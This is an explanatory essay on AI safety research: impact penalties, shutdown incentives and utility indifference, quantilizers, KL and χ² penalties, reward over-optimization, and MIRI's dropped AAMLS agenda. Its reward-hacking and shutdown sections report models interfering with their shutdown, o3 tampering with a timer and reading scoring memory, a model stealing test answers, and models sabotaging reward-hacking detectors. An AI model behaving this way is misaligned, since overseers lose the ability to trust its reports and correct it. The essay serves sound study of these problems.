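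|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The gridworlds had dozens of states and SafeLife has billions, so this was progress. It also showed that avoiding side effects doesn't always make a program worse at its job. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, protected the green cells better in some of the still worlds, but where new cells appeared at random, the program using it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

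The main tests used the training levels, and side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained on more levels. When they made the penalty much heavier, the program stopped moving. AUP also limits only what a program has learned to do, so the program can still cause serious damage while learning.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP for AI agents and addresses how to choose the weight. It replaces the extra goals with several overseers, which might be smaller language models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores. The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do, as long as their scores change when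 it does something drastic.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which can be 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a harmless one, and changes the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes that the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless outcomes to offset one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at about one in 20. Overman and Bayati proved that the rate converges to α or below, even when an adversary chooses the situations, as long as a high enough weight makes the agent safe.

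In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers used the method to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In text games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

This is a better answer to the problem of μ than lowering it by hand, at least for mistakes that people can detect and survive. The system becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong. That suits an agent that makes thousands of small changes to software, but not one whose first serious mistake would leave no chance to correct it. The method also needs a default action that really is safe.

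Language models may help with the locked house. Naiff and Goel suggested in 2023 that people could rate the impact of outcomes and a model could learn from the ratings. This is close to Christiano's view that an AI should learn from human judgements to avoid side effects. A current language model can usually tell that a house is for living in, but we don't know whether its judgement holds up when another AI is searching for plans that the language model would wrongly rate as harmless.

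### Abortable plans

People may also want to stop a plan that has already started. For the pink cars, Yudkowsky wanted plans that operators could abort at any moment with little overall impact. If π is the plan and *t* is any moment while it runs, the condition is roughly

$$D\big(P(V\mid\pi\text{ until }t\text{, then abort}),\,P(V\mid\varnothing)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small amount of impact that the operators will tolerate. The condition has to hold throughout the plan, so the AI must prepare for an abort before it begins.

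Switching off the AI isn't enough to meet this condition. If the AI has released one paint machine that copies itself every hour, there will be almost 17 million machines a day later, whether or not the AI is still running.

After an hour of work, some cars are already pink, and under this definition the surest way to reduce the overall impact would be to strip the paint off. That is offsetting, but the operators may prefer a half-painted fleet. They need to decide which finished work may stay, much as they have to decide whether the owner may enter the house.

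### Utility indifference

An abort button is useless if the AI prevents anyone from pressing it. The eighth problem in MIRI's agenda, *averting instrumental incentives*, is to design systems that have no default reason to resist shutdown, deceive their operators or compete for resources. The obvious approach, rewarding the AI for shutting down when people want it to, also gives it a reason to make people want to shut it down, perhaps by doing something frightening.

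Another approach is to make the AI unsure of its goal and have it learn from people what the goal should be. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction while it is unsure. Taylor and colleagues objected that the old incentives return as soon as it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. If it concluded that people ultimately value only the feeling of pleasure, it might gather resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

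In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined *utility indifference*, an idea that Armstrong had proposed earlier. The AI has one utility function for normal work, *U*ₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*ₛ. If someone presses the button, the AI switches to the second and receives a compensating number of points, θ:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+\theta & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

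$$\theta=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press}]$$

If painting the cars is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 1, the compensation is 9, and the AI's expected score is 10 either way. It therefore has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to guard the button.

The AI also has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to keep the button working. It won't repair a corroded wire or give a button to any helper it builds. Worse, the compensation can give it a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose rain has an even chance of ruining the paint, so the job is worth 10 points on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The AI normally expects 5. If it can arrange for people to press the button whenever it rains, the button will go unpressed only on dry days. The expected score without a press then rises to 10, the compensation rises to match, and the AI expects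 10 whatever the weather. Soares and colleagues described this as an incentive to manage the news.

Armstrong's version avoids some of this by having the AI act as if the signal to change goals will never come. But such an AI could bet at terrible odds that the signal won't come, or start jobs that are dangerous to leave unfinished.

Taylor and colleagues set out three requirements for a better design. The AI must have no incentive to cause or prevent a change of goal. It must have an incentive to preserve its ability to change goals later. And it must have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the change. In 2016 they knew of no design that met all three. The first two are hard to combine because an AI that is purely indifferent to a change of goal has no reason to protect that mechanism. They also considered an AI that knows it is flawed and so defers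 to people who want to shut it down, but it would need a model of its possible flaws, and that model might be flawed too.

### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed removing the incentive to resist shutdown by giving the AI no preference between runs of different lengths. The AI would prefer painting four cars in an hour to painting three in an hour, but it would have no preference between a run that ends after one hour and one that ends after ten, however many cars it painted in each.

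Thornley's gap differs from indifference. If an AI is indifferent between painting 3 cars in one hour and 100 in ten hours, adding one car to either option makes it prefer that option. An AI with Thornley's gap would still have no preference. Thornley argued that it would therefore not accept even a small loss to hasten or delay its shutdown.

To train such an AI, Thornley and colleagues reduced its reward each time it repeated a run of the same length. It then gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can at each one. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), they tested this in gridworlds where a program collected coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. Programs trained with an ordinary reward settled on one length, while those trained with the new reward chose long and short runs about equally often and collected nearly the maximum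 coin value available in each.

These were very simple programs, so the results show that the reward can produce the intended pattern, but not that a capable AI would keep it in an unfamiliar situation. The design also doesn't meet the agenda's second requirement. An AI's unwillingness to use resources to delay its shutdown doesn't by itself make it willing to use them to repair a broken off switch, so its designers would have to make maintaining the switch part of its job.

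## Making an AI try no harder than the task needs

An AI that doesn't interfere with its off switch may still put far more effort into a task than the task needs. *Mild optimization*, the seventh problem on MIRI's 2016 agenda, is to design an AI that does a job well enough and then stops trying to do it better. In an example from Arbital's page *Mild optimization*, someone asks for one pink car. The AI paints one car pink and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The page lists thirteen other names for the idea, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

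Neither a bounded goal nor an impact penalty makes an AI mild. The AI that endlessly recounts its 1,000 paperclips has a bounded goal, and an AI with an impact penalty can go to extremes to minimize it. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that does everything it can to keep bystanders from noticing it while it works. Mildness alone isn't enough, because an easy plan, such as releasing a single self-copying paint machine, can still be a disaster.

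Many AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they weren't powerful. Developers also limited some on purpose, for example by restricting how many moves ahead a chess program could search so that people would enjoy playing it. Taylor and colleagues considered a general version of this, a penalty for applying more intelligence than a job needs, but nobody knew how to measure that. Yudkowsky made the problem harder by also requiring that a mild AI not approve of building anything that tries harder than it does.

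### Satisficing

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described people who *satisfice*, meaning they take an option that is good enough and stop looking for the best one. Bostrom suggested building AIs that do the same. An AI of this kind would have a threshold, such as a 99.9 percent chance of success, and could carry out any plan that reached it.

Suppose an AI is ordered to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well have more than a 99.9 percent chance of producing 1,234,567, so the AI can accept it. The threshold rules out plans that are too unlikely to succeed but doesn't limit how extreme an acceptable plan can be, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged. Satisficing works if the AI considers easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will.

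A threshold on expected utility also allows strange gambles. If an AI has to expect at least nine paperclips, it could accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly make none.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming one can only raise the expected utility. If the original job is complicated and the rewriting is simple, the satisficer may find it easier to rewrite itself than to do the job.

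One reader supplied an example. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them and take ten instead. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 9=8.5$$

which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected nine. Rewriting herself as a maximizer therefore meets her target, and staying as she is does not. Another reader replied that she could avoid the rewriting if she chose her whole strategy before the toss, but she would then behave just as the maximizer does.

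The title of Armstrong's post is slightly too strong. As several readers noted, a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to change. The bigger problem is that it has no reason not to change either. The rule doesn't specify which acceptable plan the AI will choose, so its behaviour depends on which one it happens to think of first. Similarly, a satisficer that can't alter its own code may find that the simplest way to get paperclips is to build a machine that gathers resources without limit, and the machine may carry on after the satisficer is satisfied. Armstrong had also tried requiring the AI to stay satisfied in the future, but it could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

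### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits how selective an AI can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. A quantilizer needs three things: a utility function *U*, a fraction *q* and a *base distribution* γ. The base distribution gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a competent human, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ:

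$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cut-off gets only enough probability to bring the total to 1. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses among the actions the trusted source might take.

The guarantee concerns harm that the utility function leaves out. Let *c(a)* be the hidden cost of an action, which nobody has written down and which is never negative. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely under *Q* as under γ, so

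$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted source, whatever the cost turns out to be.

Suppose *q* = 0.01 and the base distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely plans for painting a fleet of cars. The highest-scoring plan uses a cheap paint that gives off poisonous gas. It would do $10 million of damage, which the score ignores. The other plans are harmless.

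| Who chooses | Chance of the poisonous plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| The base distribution | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| The 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| A maximizer | Certain | $10 million |

The quantilizer does a hundredth as much expected damage as the maximizer and 100 times as much as the base distribution, which is exactly the limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The protection disappears if bad plans are common among the best-scoring plans. If 50 of the best 100 plans used the poisonous paint, the quantilizer would choose one of them half the time.

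Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher expected utility under the same guarantee. The guarantee requires the expected hidden cost to be at most 1/*q* times the base level for every possible cost function. If a rule gave any action a probability above γ(*a*)/*q*, it would break this limit when that action was the only costly one. So γ(*a*)/*q* is the highest probability an action can have. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

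The same limit applies to building a maximizer. If one in a million of the human painters' plans would involve building a superintelligent helper, a 0.01-quantilizer will build one at most once in 10,000 times. Arbital considers this limit, which a satisficer lacks, the important idea in Taylor's proposal.

Quantilizing does not by itself remove the incentive to gain power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that this tendency isn't unique to maximizers. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. For every set of scores that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's gives two sets that make survival best. Any way of choosing that responds to such swaps will therefore keep Pac-Man alive under most settings of the scores, and an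 appendix covers quantilizers. The result is about the number of possible settings and doesn't give the probability that a particular AI will seize power. For a quantilizer, that probability depends on how often actions drawn from its base distribution would seize power.

### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee is for one decision. If an AI makes *T* decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence of actions can become up to

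$$\left(\frac1q\right)^{T}$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01 and three decisions, that is a million times. A disaster that requires three unusual choices, which human painters would make together once in a billion jobs, could happen once in a thousand.

If every decision does its own hidden harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most 100 times the base level. But some harm comes only from a combination of decisions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes either equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. The trading program could deliberately choose a sequence of trades that spells out the code of a hostile AI, even though no single trade would be more than twice as likely as before.

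Quantilizing the whole plan at once is safer because it restores the original limit, but it gives up most of the benefit. Suppose an AI does 100 separate jobs, and an action drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1 on each, for an average total of 50 points. Quantilizing each job at *q* = 0.01 raises the total to about 99.5 points, but the limit on hidden harm becomes a factor of 100 to the power of 100. Quantilizing all 100 jobs together keeps that factor at 100 but gives only about 58 points.

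*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied a different version for an agent in a world where the reported reward is falsely high in some places. The agent picks at random among the places whose reported reward is above a threshold, so it usually ends up somewhere with an accurate reward if most of those places have one. The analysis assumes that the agent can get from any place to any other, which excludes mistakes it can't undo. The paper leaves open how an agent could set the threshold for itself.

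### Finding a safe base distribution

Taylor and colleagues considered the base distribution the main difficulty. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task. Car painting may meet both conditions because people already paint cars well, but the jobs that would justify a task-directed AGI probably don't. If only one in a billion attempts by human engineers would produce a working brain scanner, then *q* has to be about one in a billion, and the hidden harm can be a billion times what it is under the base distribution.

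A tiny *q* is also hard to implement. When *q* is 0.01, a program can draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them, and choose at random from the best 100. If *q* were one in a billion, the program would need billions of draws to find even a few candidates. Its developers would want it to search for good designs directly instead, but they would then need another way to ensure that its choice was no more selective than *q* allows.

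*Embedded Agency* also raises a concern about how people would set *q*. Lowering *q* raises the risk while seeming to improve performance, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A company whose 0.01-quantilizer has worked well for a year has an obvious reason to lower *q* to 0.001.

Even ordinary human behaviour may be a poor base distribution if it has large effects that cancel out. Suppose half of people's everyday actions do 100 points of hidden good in the long run and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. These effects average to zero, so the base distribution looks safe, but a quantilizer might happen to select mostly from the harmful half. Taylor's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only harm and not the good that the quantilizer loses.

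### Carey's tests

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds and then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. He split the true value of an action into the score that the designer wrote down, *U*, and an unwritten part, *I*. People's demonstrations are good enough if *I* averages at least −*k* over them. If *I* is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

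$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If *I* can be positive without limit but has a lowest possible value, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing *U* has the best guarantee. If *I* has no limit in either direction, only copying has one. Quantilizing therefore suits a score that makes actions look better than they are.

Each test gave a program a misleading score and recordings of people playing. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. The program that maximized this score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the score rewards it for leaning forward. The program that maximized this score leaned and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two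 bumpers and nudging the table. Carey counted this as cheating.

In all three tests, the maximizers got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. Plain copying was harder to beat. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer hopped much better than a program that had learned from all the recordings, but with larger values of *q* it hardly improved on copying. In the car and pinball tests, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. The theory offered a guarantee only in the pinball test.

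The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but Carey's programs only approximated one by learning from the highest-scoring recordings. He had 3,835 recordings of hopping and 380 of pinball. The top 1 percent was about 38 recordings of hopping and about four of pinball, and four is very few to learn from.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. By the time of Carey's tests, however, language models were starting to supply the usable base distribution it lacked. A program can draw any number of samples from a model that has learned to predict human writing.

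### Best-of-*n* sampling and KL penalties

The simplest way to use such a model is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes *n* answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is close to quantilizing. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it at least once in *n* tries, so best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a 0.01-quantilizer. It is slightly less effective, because about 37 percent of the time none of the 100 answers is in the top 1 percent.

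Best-of-*n* needs *n* times as much computing power for every answer, so companies usually train the model to score well instead. To stop it from drifting too far from where it started, they often subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, training maximizes

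$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here *R* is the score, β is the weight on the penalty, and the sum is the KL divergence. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each answer, averaged over the answers the trained model gives.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model pursues such a score too hard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached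 a peak and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_n d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β*ₙ* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β*ₙ*, and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more data, allowed more optimization before the decline.

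This decline is called *reward over-optimization*, and it is the failure that mild optimization was supposed to prevent. In the paper's experiments with reinforcement learning, the KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a model could reach at a given distance. It mostly made the model stop sooner, much as ending the training early would have.

### What a KL penalty allows

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even if the model often takes one terrible action. Suppose the original model takes that action one time in a million. A policy that takes it 10 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the original has a KL divergence of only about 1.1, far less than a quantilizer's.

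| Rule | Chance of the one-in-a-million action | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | At most 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Best of 100 | At most about 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | About 49 |
| The action 10 percent of the time, otherwise the original | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | About 10,000 |

The last column shows the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which averages the ratio π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. With this measure, the third policy's penalty is about 100 times the quantilizer's, whereas with KL the third policy's penalty is the smallest of the three.

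In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that this can completely defeat a KL penalty, depending on how the errors in the score are distributed. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and do no better at the real task than the original model. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score of one million to an answer that the original model writes once in a billion times. A model that writes it once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the errors have thinner tails and don't depend on true quality, optimizing the score does improve the real result. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have thin tails, so this failure may not explain over-optimization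 in present systems.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness. The original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In situations unlike its data, a careful predictor must give some probability to many things the person would never do. If the person would take an action one time in a trillion but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for taking it falls from about 28 to about 7. An AI pursuing a high score then has a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, where the penalty restrains it least. The same weakness would affect a quantilizer that learned its base distribution by imitation.

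### Reward hacking by recent models

Much of the training behind recent reasoning models uses a different kind of score, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. These models have to move a long way from where they started, and some developers have dropped the KL penalty. By holding a model close to human behaviour, the penalty would also have stopped it from learning to solve harder problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out for this reason.

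A test that a program has to pass is harder to fool than a preference model, but models still find ways to fool it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did it in 0.7 percent of attempts at one set of tasks and in about 30 percent at another, where it could see how its work would be scored. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked the model ten times whether the user had wanted this, it answered no every time. The OpenAI model that broke into another company in July 2026 to steal the answers to a hacking test did much the same thing on a larger scale.

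Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers later asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced such misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although it still cheated in nearly every case. This method limits the damage from over-optimization but doesn't make the model try any less hard.

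*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) changes the penalty. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when a score correlates with real success under the original policy, but optimizing the score makes the real result worse. The paper proves that a χ² penalty gives a lower limit on the true improvement. The penalty applies to how often the AI reaches each situation rather than to each separate choice, because a few slightly unusual choices can lead to a very unusual situation. This generally worked better than the usual KL penalty on actions in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood sugar management, and in training a chatbot.

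Huang, Block and colleagues proved a related result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). When the reward model is imperfect, best-of-*n* sampling gets worse once *n* is too large. A sampling method based on a χ² penalty avoids this decline as computing power increases.

These penalties come much closer to Taylor's limit than a KL penalty does, since they become very large when a model concentrates on actions its base would almost never take. They also share the quantilizer's main difficulty, which is that someone has to supply a policy that is already fairly safe and decide how far the AI may depart from it. Overman and Bayati's method, which raises the weight on a penalty after each observed mistake, could help with that decision when the mistakes are small enough to survive.

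### Aspirations instead of maximums

The designs so far give the AI a score to raise and limit how far it goes. Jacobs (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, describes a project called SatisfIA, whose agents have no score to maximize. They instead have *aspirations*, constraints that the result should meet. In the simplest case, the agent has to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target.

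Suppose the target is 1,000 paperclips, and the agent has one plan that it expects to produce 900 and another that it expects to produce 1,200. It can choose the first with a probability of two thirds and the second with a probability of one third:

$$\tfrac23\cdot 900+\tfrac13\cdot 1200=1000$$

Making as many paperclips as possible would miss the target by a wide margin, so this agent rejects that plan, which a satisficer might accept. It also has no reason to keep recounting the paperclips, because it isn't trying to push a probability towards 1. Usually many combinations of plans meet the target, so the designers can favor ones that seem safer.

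An agent whose aspiration is an expected value of 1,000 paperclips can still choose an extreme plan. A one in a thousand chance of a million paperclips meets this target, and so does a plan that makes exactly 1,000 and floods the workshop. The agent might even build a maximizer and arrange for it to stop at the right number. Aspirations remove the pressure to go to extremes, but a safe agent of this kind still needs a rule for rejecting extreme plans that happen to hit the target.

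## Why MIRI set the work aside

MIRI grouped conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization into one research programme, but kept it fully staffed for only about a year. In May 2016, MIRI announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on the programme for at least the next year. Taylor wrote that much of the work would concern task-directed AI. She hoped to learn whether such an AI was feasible, and whether anyone could make useful progress on its safety so early.

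MIRI called this the AAMLS agenda, after the initials of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The rest of the team kept working on *agent foundations*, an agenda from 2014 about how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. By August, when MIRI updated its strategy, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey had joined the AAMLS work, and Soares expected it to take up about half of MIRI's research effort.

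### The progress scores

Soares, and later Scott Garrabrant, graded MIRI's progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). They also predicted each year's grades. MIRI classed most AAMLS work under two headings. *Error tolerance* means limiting the harm that an imperfect AI can do, and *value specification* means giving an AI a better approximation of what people want. The grades below come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* and *2018 research plans and predictions*, with the predictions in brackets.

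| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| How an AI can trust a more capable successor | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

Soares had predicted modest progress in both AAMLS areas for 2016, and both fell short. The grades are rough, though. He based each one on the largest single result in the area, so ten small results counted for no more than one. Both areas scored 1 in 2015, the year Taylor published the quantilizer, which suggests that he graded strictly. The agenda also had less than eight months in 2016 to produce results.

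A change of categories in 2018 makes the record look better than it was. MIRI merged most of the work on error tolerance, value specification and trust in successors into a category called *robust delegation*, which got a 4 for 2017. Under the old headings, the work on successors got a 4, error tolerance a 2 and value specification a 1.

### The agenda fades

In March 2017, ten months after the launch, Soares predicted only limited progress in both areas over the coming year. He counted only results that MIRI would make public, and he considered how hard the problems were and how many hours researchers would spend on them. Taylor, who led the agenda, had recently been working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different problem, the risk that a learning process would produce agents with aims of their own.

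The April update also promised an essay on task-directed AGI and ways to limit what an AGI works on, but the essay apparently never came out. MIRI's reviews of 2017 and 2018 list the essays it released in those years, and none is on that subject. The closest published text is the short plan in the December 2017 fundraising post. In the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger told Rice that a November 2018 update covered MIRI's own plans, and that he didn't expect any big essays on wider strategy in the next six months.

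In its review of 2017, published late in 2018, MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS because it had so far found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. It still considered the problems highly important and wrote that it regularly returned to them. It added that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

By then MIRI had no category for the agenda as a whole. Garrabrant planned to use "other" for any progress closer to machine learning than to agent foundations. MIRI rated "other" a 2 for 2018, but the work it listed there included an introduction to agent foundations, a set of mathematical exercises and a history of an earlier result.

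### Intractable, or short of people

MIRI's explanation fits its grades, since the two AAMLS areas scored below the others in both 2015 and 2016. But other researchers soon made progress on some of the same problems. Krakovna and Turner had working penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds by 2019, and later theorists found better limits on over-optimization. None of that would have satisfied MIRI, which wanted methods that would hold for an AI far more capable than its makers. The problems were tractable as ordinary machine learning research, but it is harder to say whether they were tractable at the level MIRI cared about, because a few researchers working for a year could hardly have settled it.

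The departures mattered because the team was small. According to MIRI, they were the main reason it spent less than planned in 2017. Its accounts don't establish whether the departures were a cause or a result of the work stalling. MIRI ran a workshop on the agenda that year, so it hadn't simply abandoned the problems.

MIRI could have afforded to replace the AAMLS researchers who left. Donors gave it about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and it hired five research staff. But it was also starting new projects that needed engineers, and it found engineers much easier to recruit than theorists for agent foundations. The AAMLS work may have stopped when it did because its researchers left, but the reason it didn't start again is that MIRI chose to build up the new projects instead.

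### Shorter timelines and private research

Senior staff at MIRI had also come to expect AGI sooner. In the April 2017 update, they cited growing investment in AI and the success of AlphaGo, a program that beat top human Go players without any major new idea. On average, the research staff considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

Shorter timelines were a reason to continue the AAMLS agenda. Its researchers had designed it for a world in which AGI would arrive soon and resemble existing machine learning, and MIRI had concluded that shorter timelines made such a world more likely. Shorter timelines could count against the agenda only if MIRI thought the researchers could not finish the work in time.

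From early 2017 MIRI also published less. It wanted to avoid giving AGI developers ideas that might speed them up, and to spare its researchers from weighing that danger for every result. In 2018 it kept even more of its work private than Garrabrant had expected. Some AAMLS work may therefore have continued in private, but secrecy doesn't explain the decline, because MIRI openly reported reducing its effort.

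### Goals that nobody chose

The problem Taylor had turned to raised a more basic doubt about the agenda. It first arose in *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Some of those programs might contain agents, which could predict accurately until a false prediction served their own purposes. Ordinary training might have a similar problem, since it searches for a network that performs well and might find one with a goal its designers didn't give it.

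Suppose designers train a network to paint cars, with a score that rewards finished cars and subtracts a penalty for impact. After each of 10,000 practice jobs, inspectors look for damage and set the penalty. A network whose goal is to paint cars without disturbing anything gets full marks, but so does one whose goal is for the inspectors to find no damage, as long as it hasn't yet had a good chance to deceive them. Training can't distinguish these goals because it adjusts the network according to its score. Even with an excellent impact measure, the designers may end up with a system that doesn't have the goal of avoiding impact.

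MIRI called this problem *subsystem alignment*. In its review of 2017, MIRI described starting work on it as one of its more significant research shifts that year, and in 2018 it made subsystem alignment a separate research category. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI research intern, then wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, which made the problem much better known.

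Most AAMLS problems concern which goal to give an AI, and solving them would be of little use if developers could not make a trained system adopt that goal. Some parts of the agenda depend on this less. For example, a quantilizer limits how selective a choice can be, whatever goal the model behind it has.

This problem may have contributed, since the agenda's leader was working on it just as the agenda lost momentum, but MIRI did not give it as a reason for dropping AAMLS. The older questions still matter despite this problem, because developers who learned how to give a trained system a goal of their choice would still need to know how to write a limited one.

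### The plan without the agenda

MIRI kept the plan that the agenda was meant to serve. In December 2017, it still expected that people would most likely get through the dangerous period with a task-directed AGI's help (MIRI 2017). Its own research was for an earlier step, steering developers towards kinds of AGI that people could understand. Before anyone could limit a system to a few engineering jobs, they would need to know which problems each part of it was working on. MIRI therefore saw no contradiction in keeping the plan while doing less work on impact measures.

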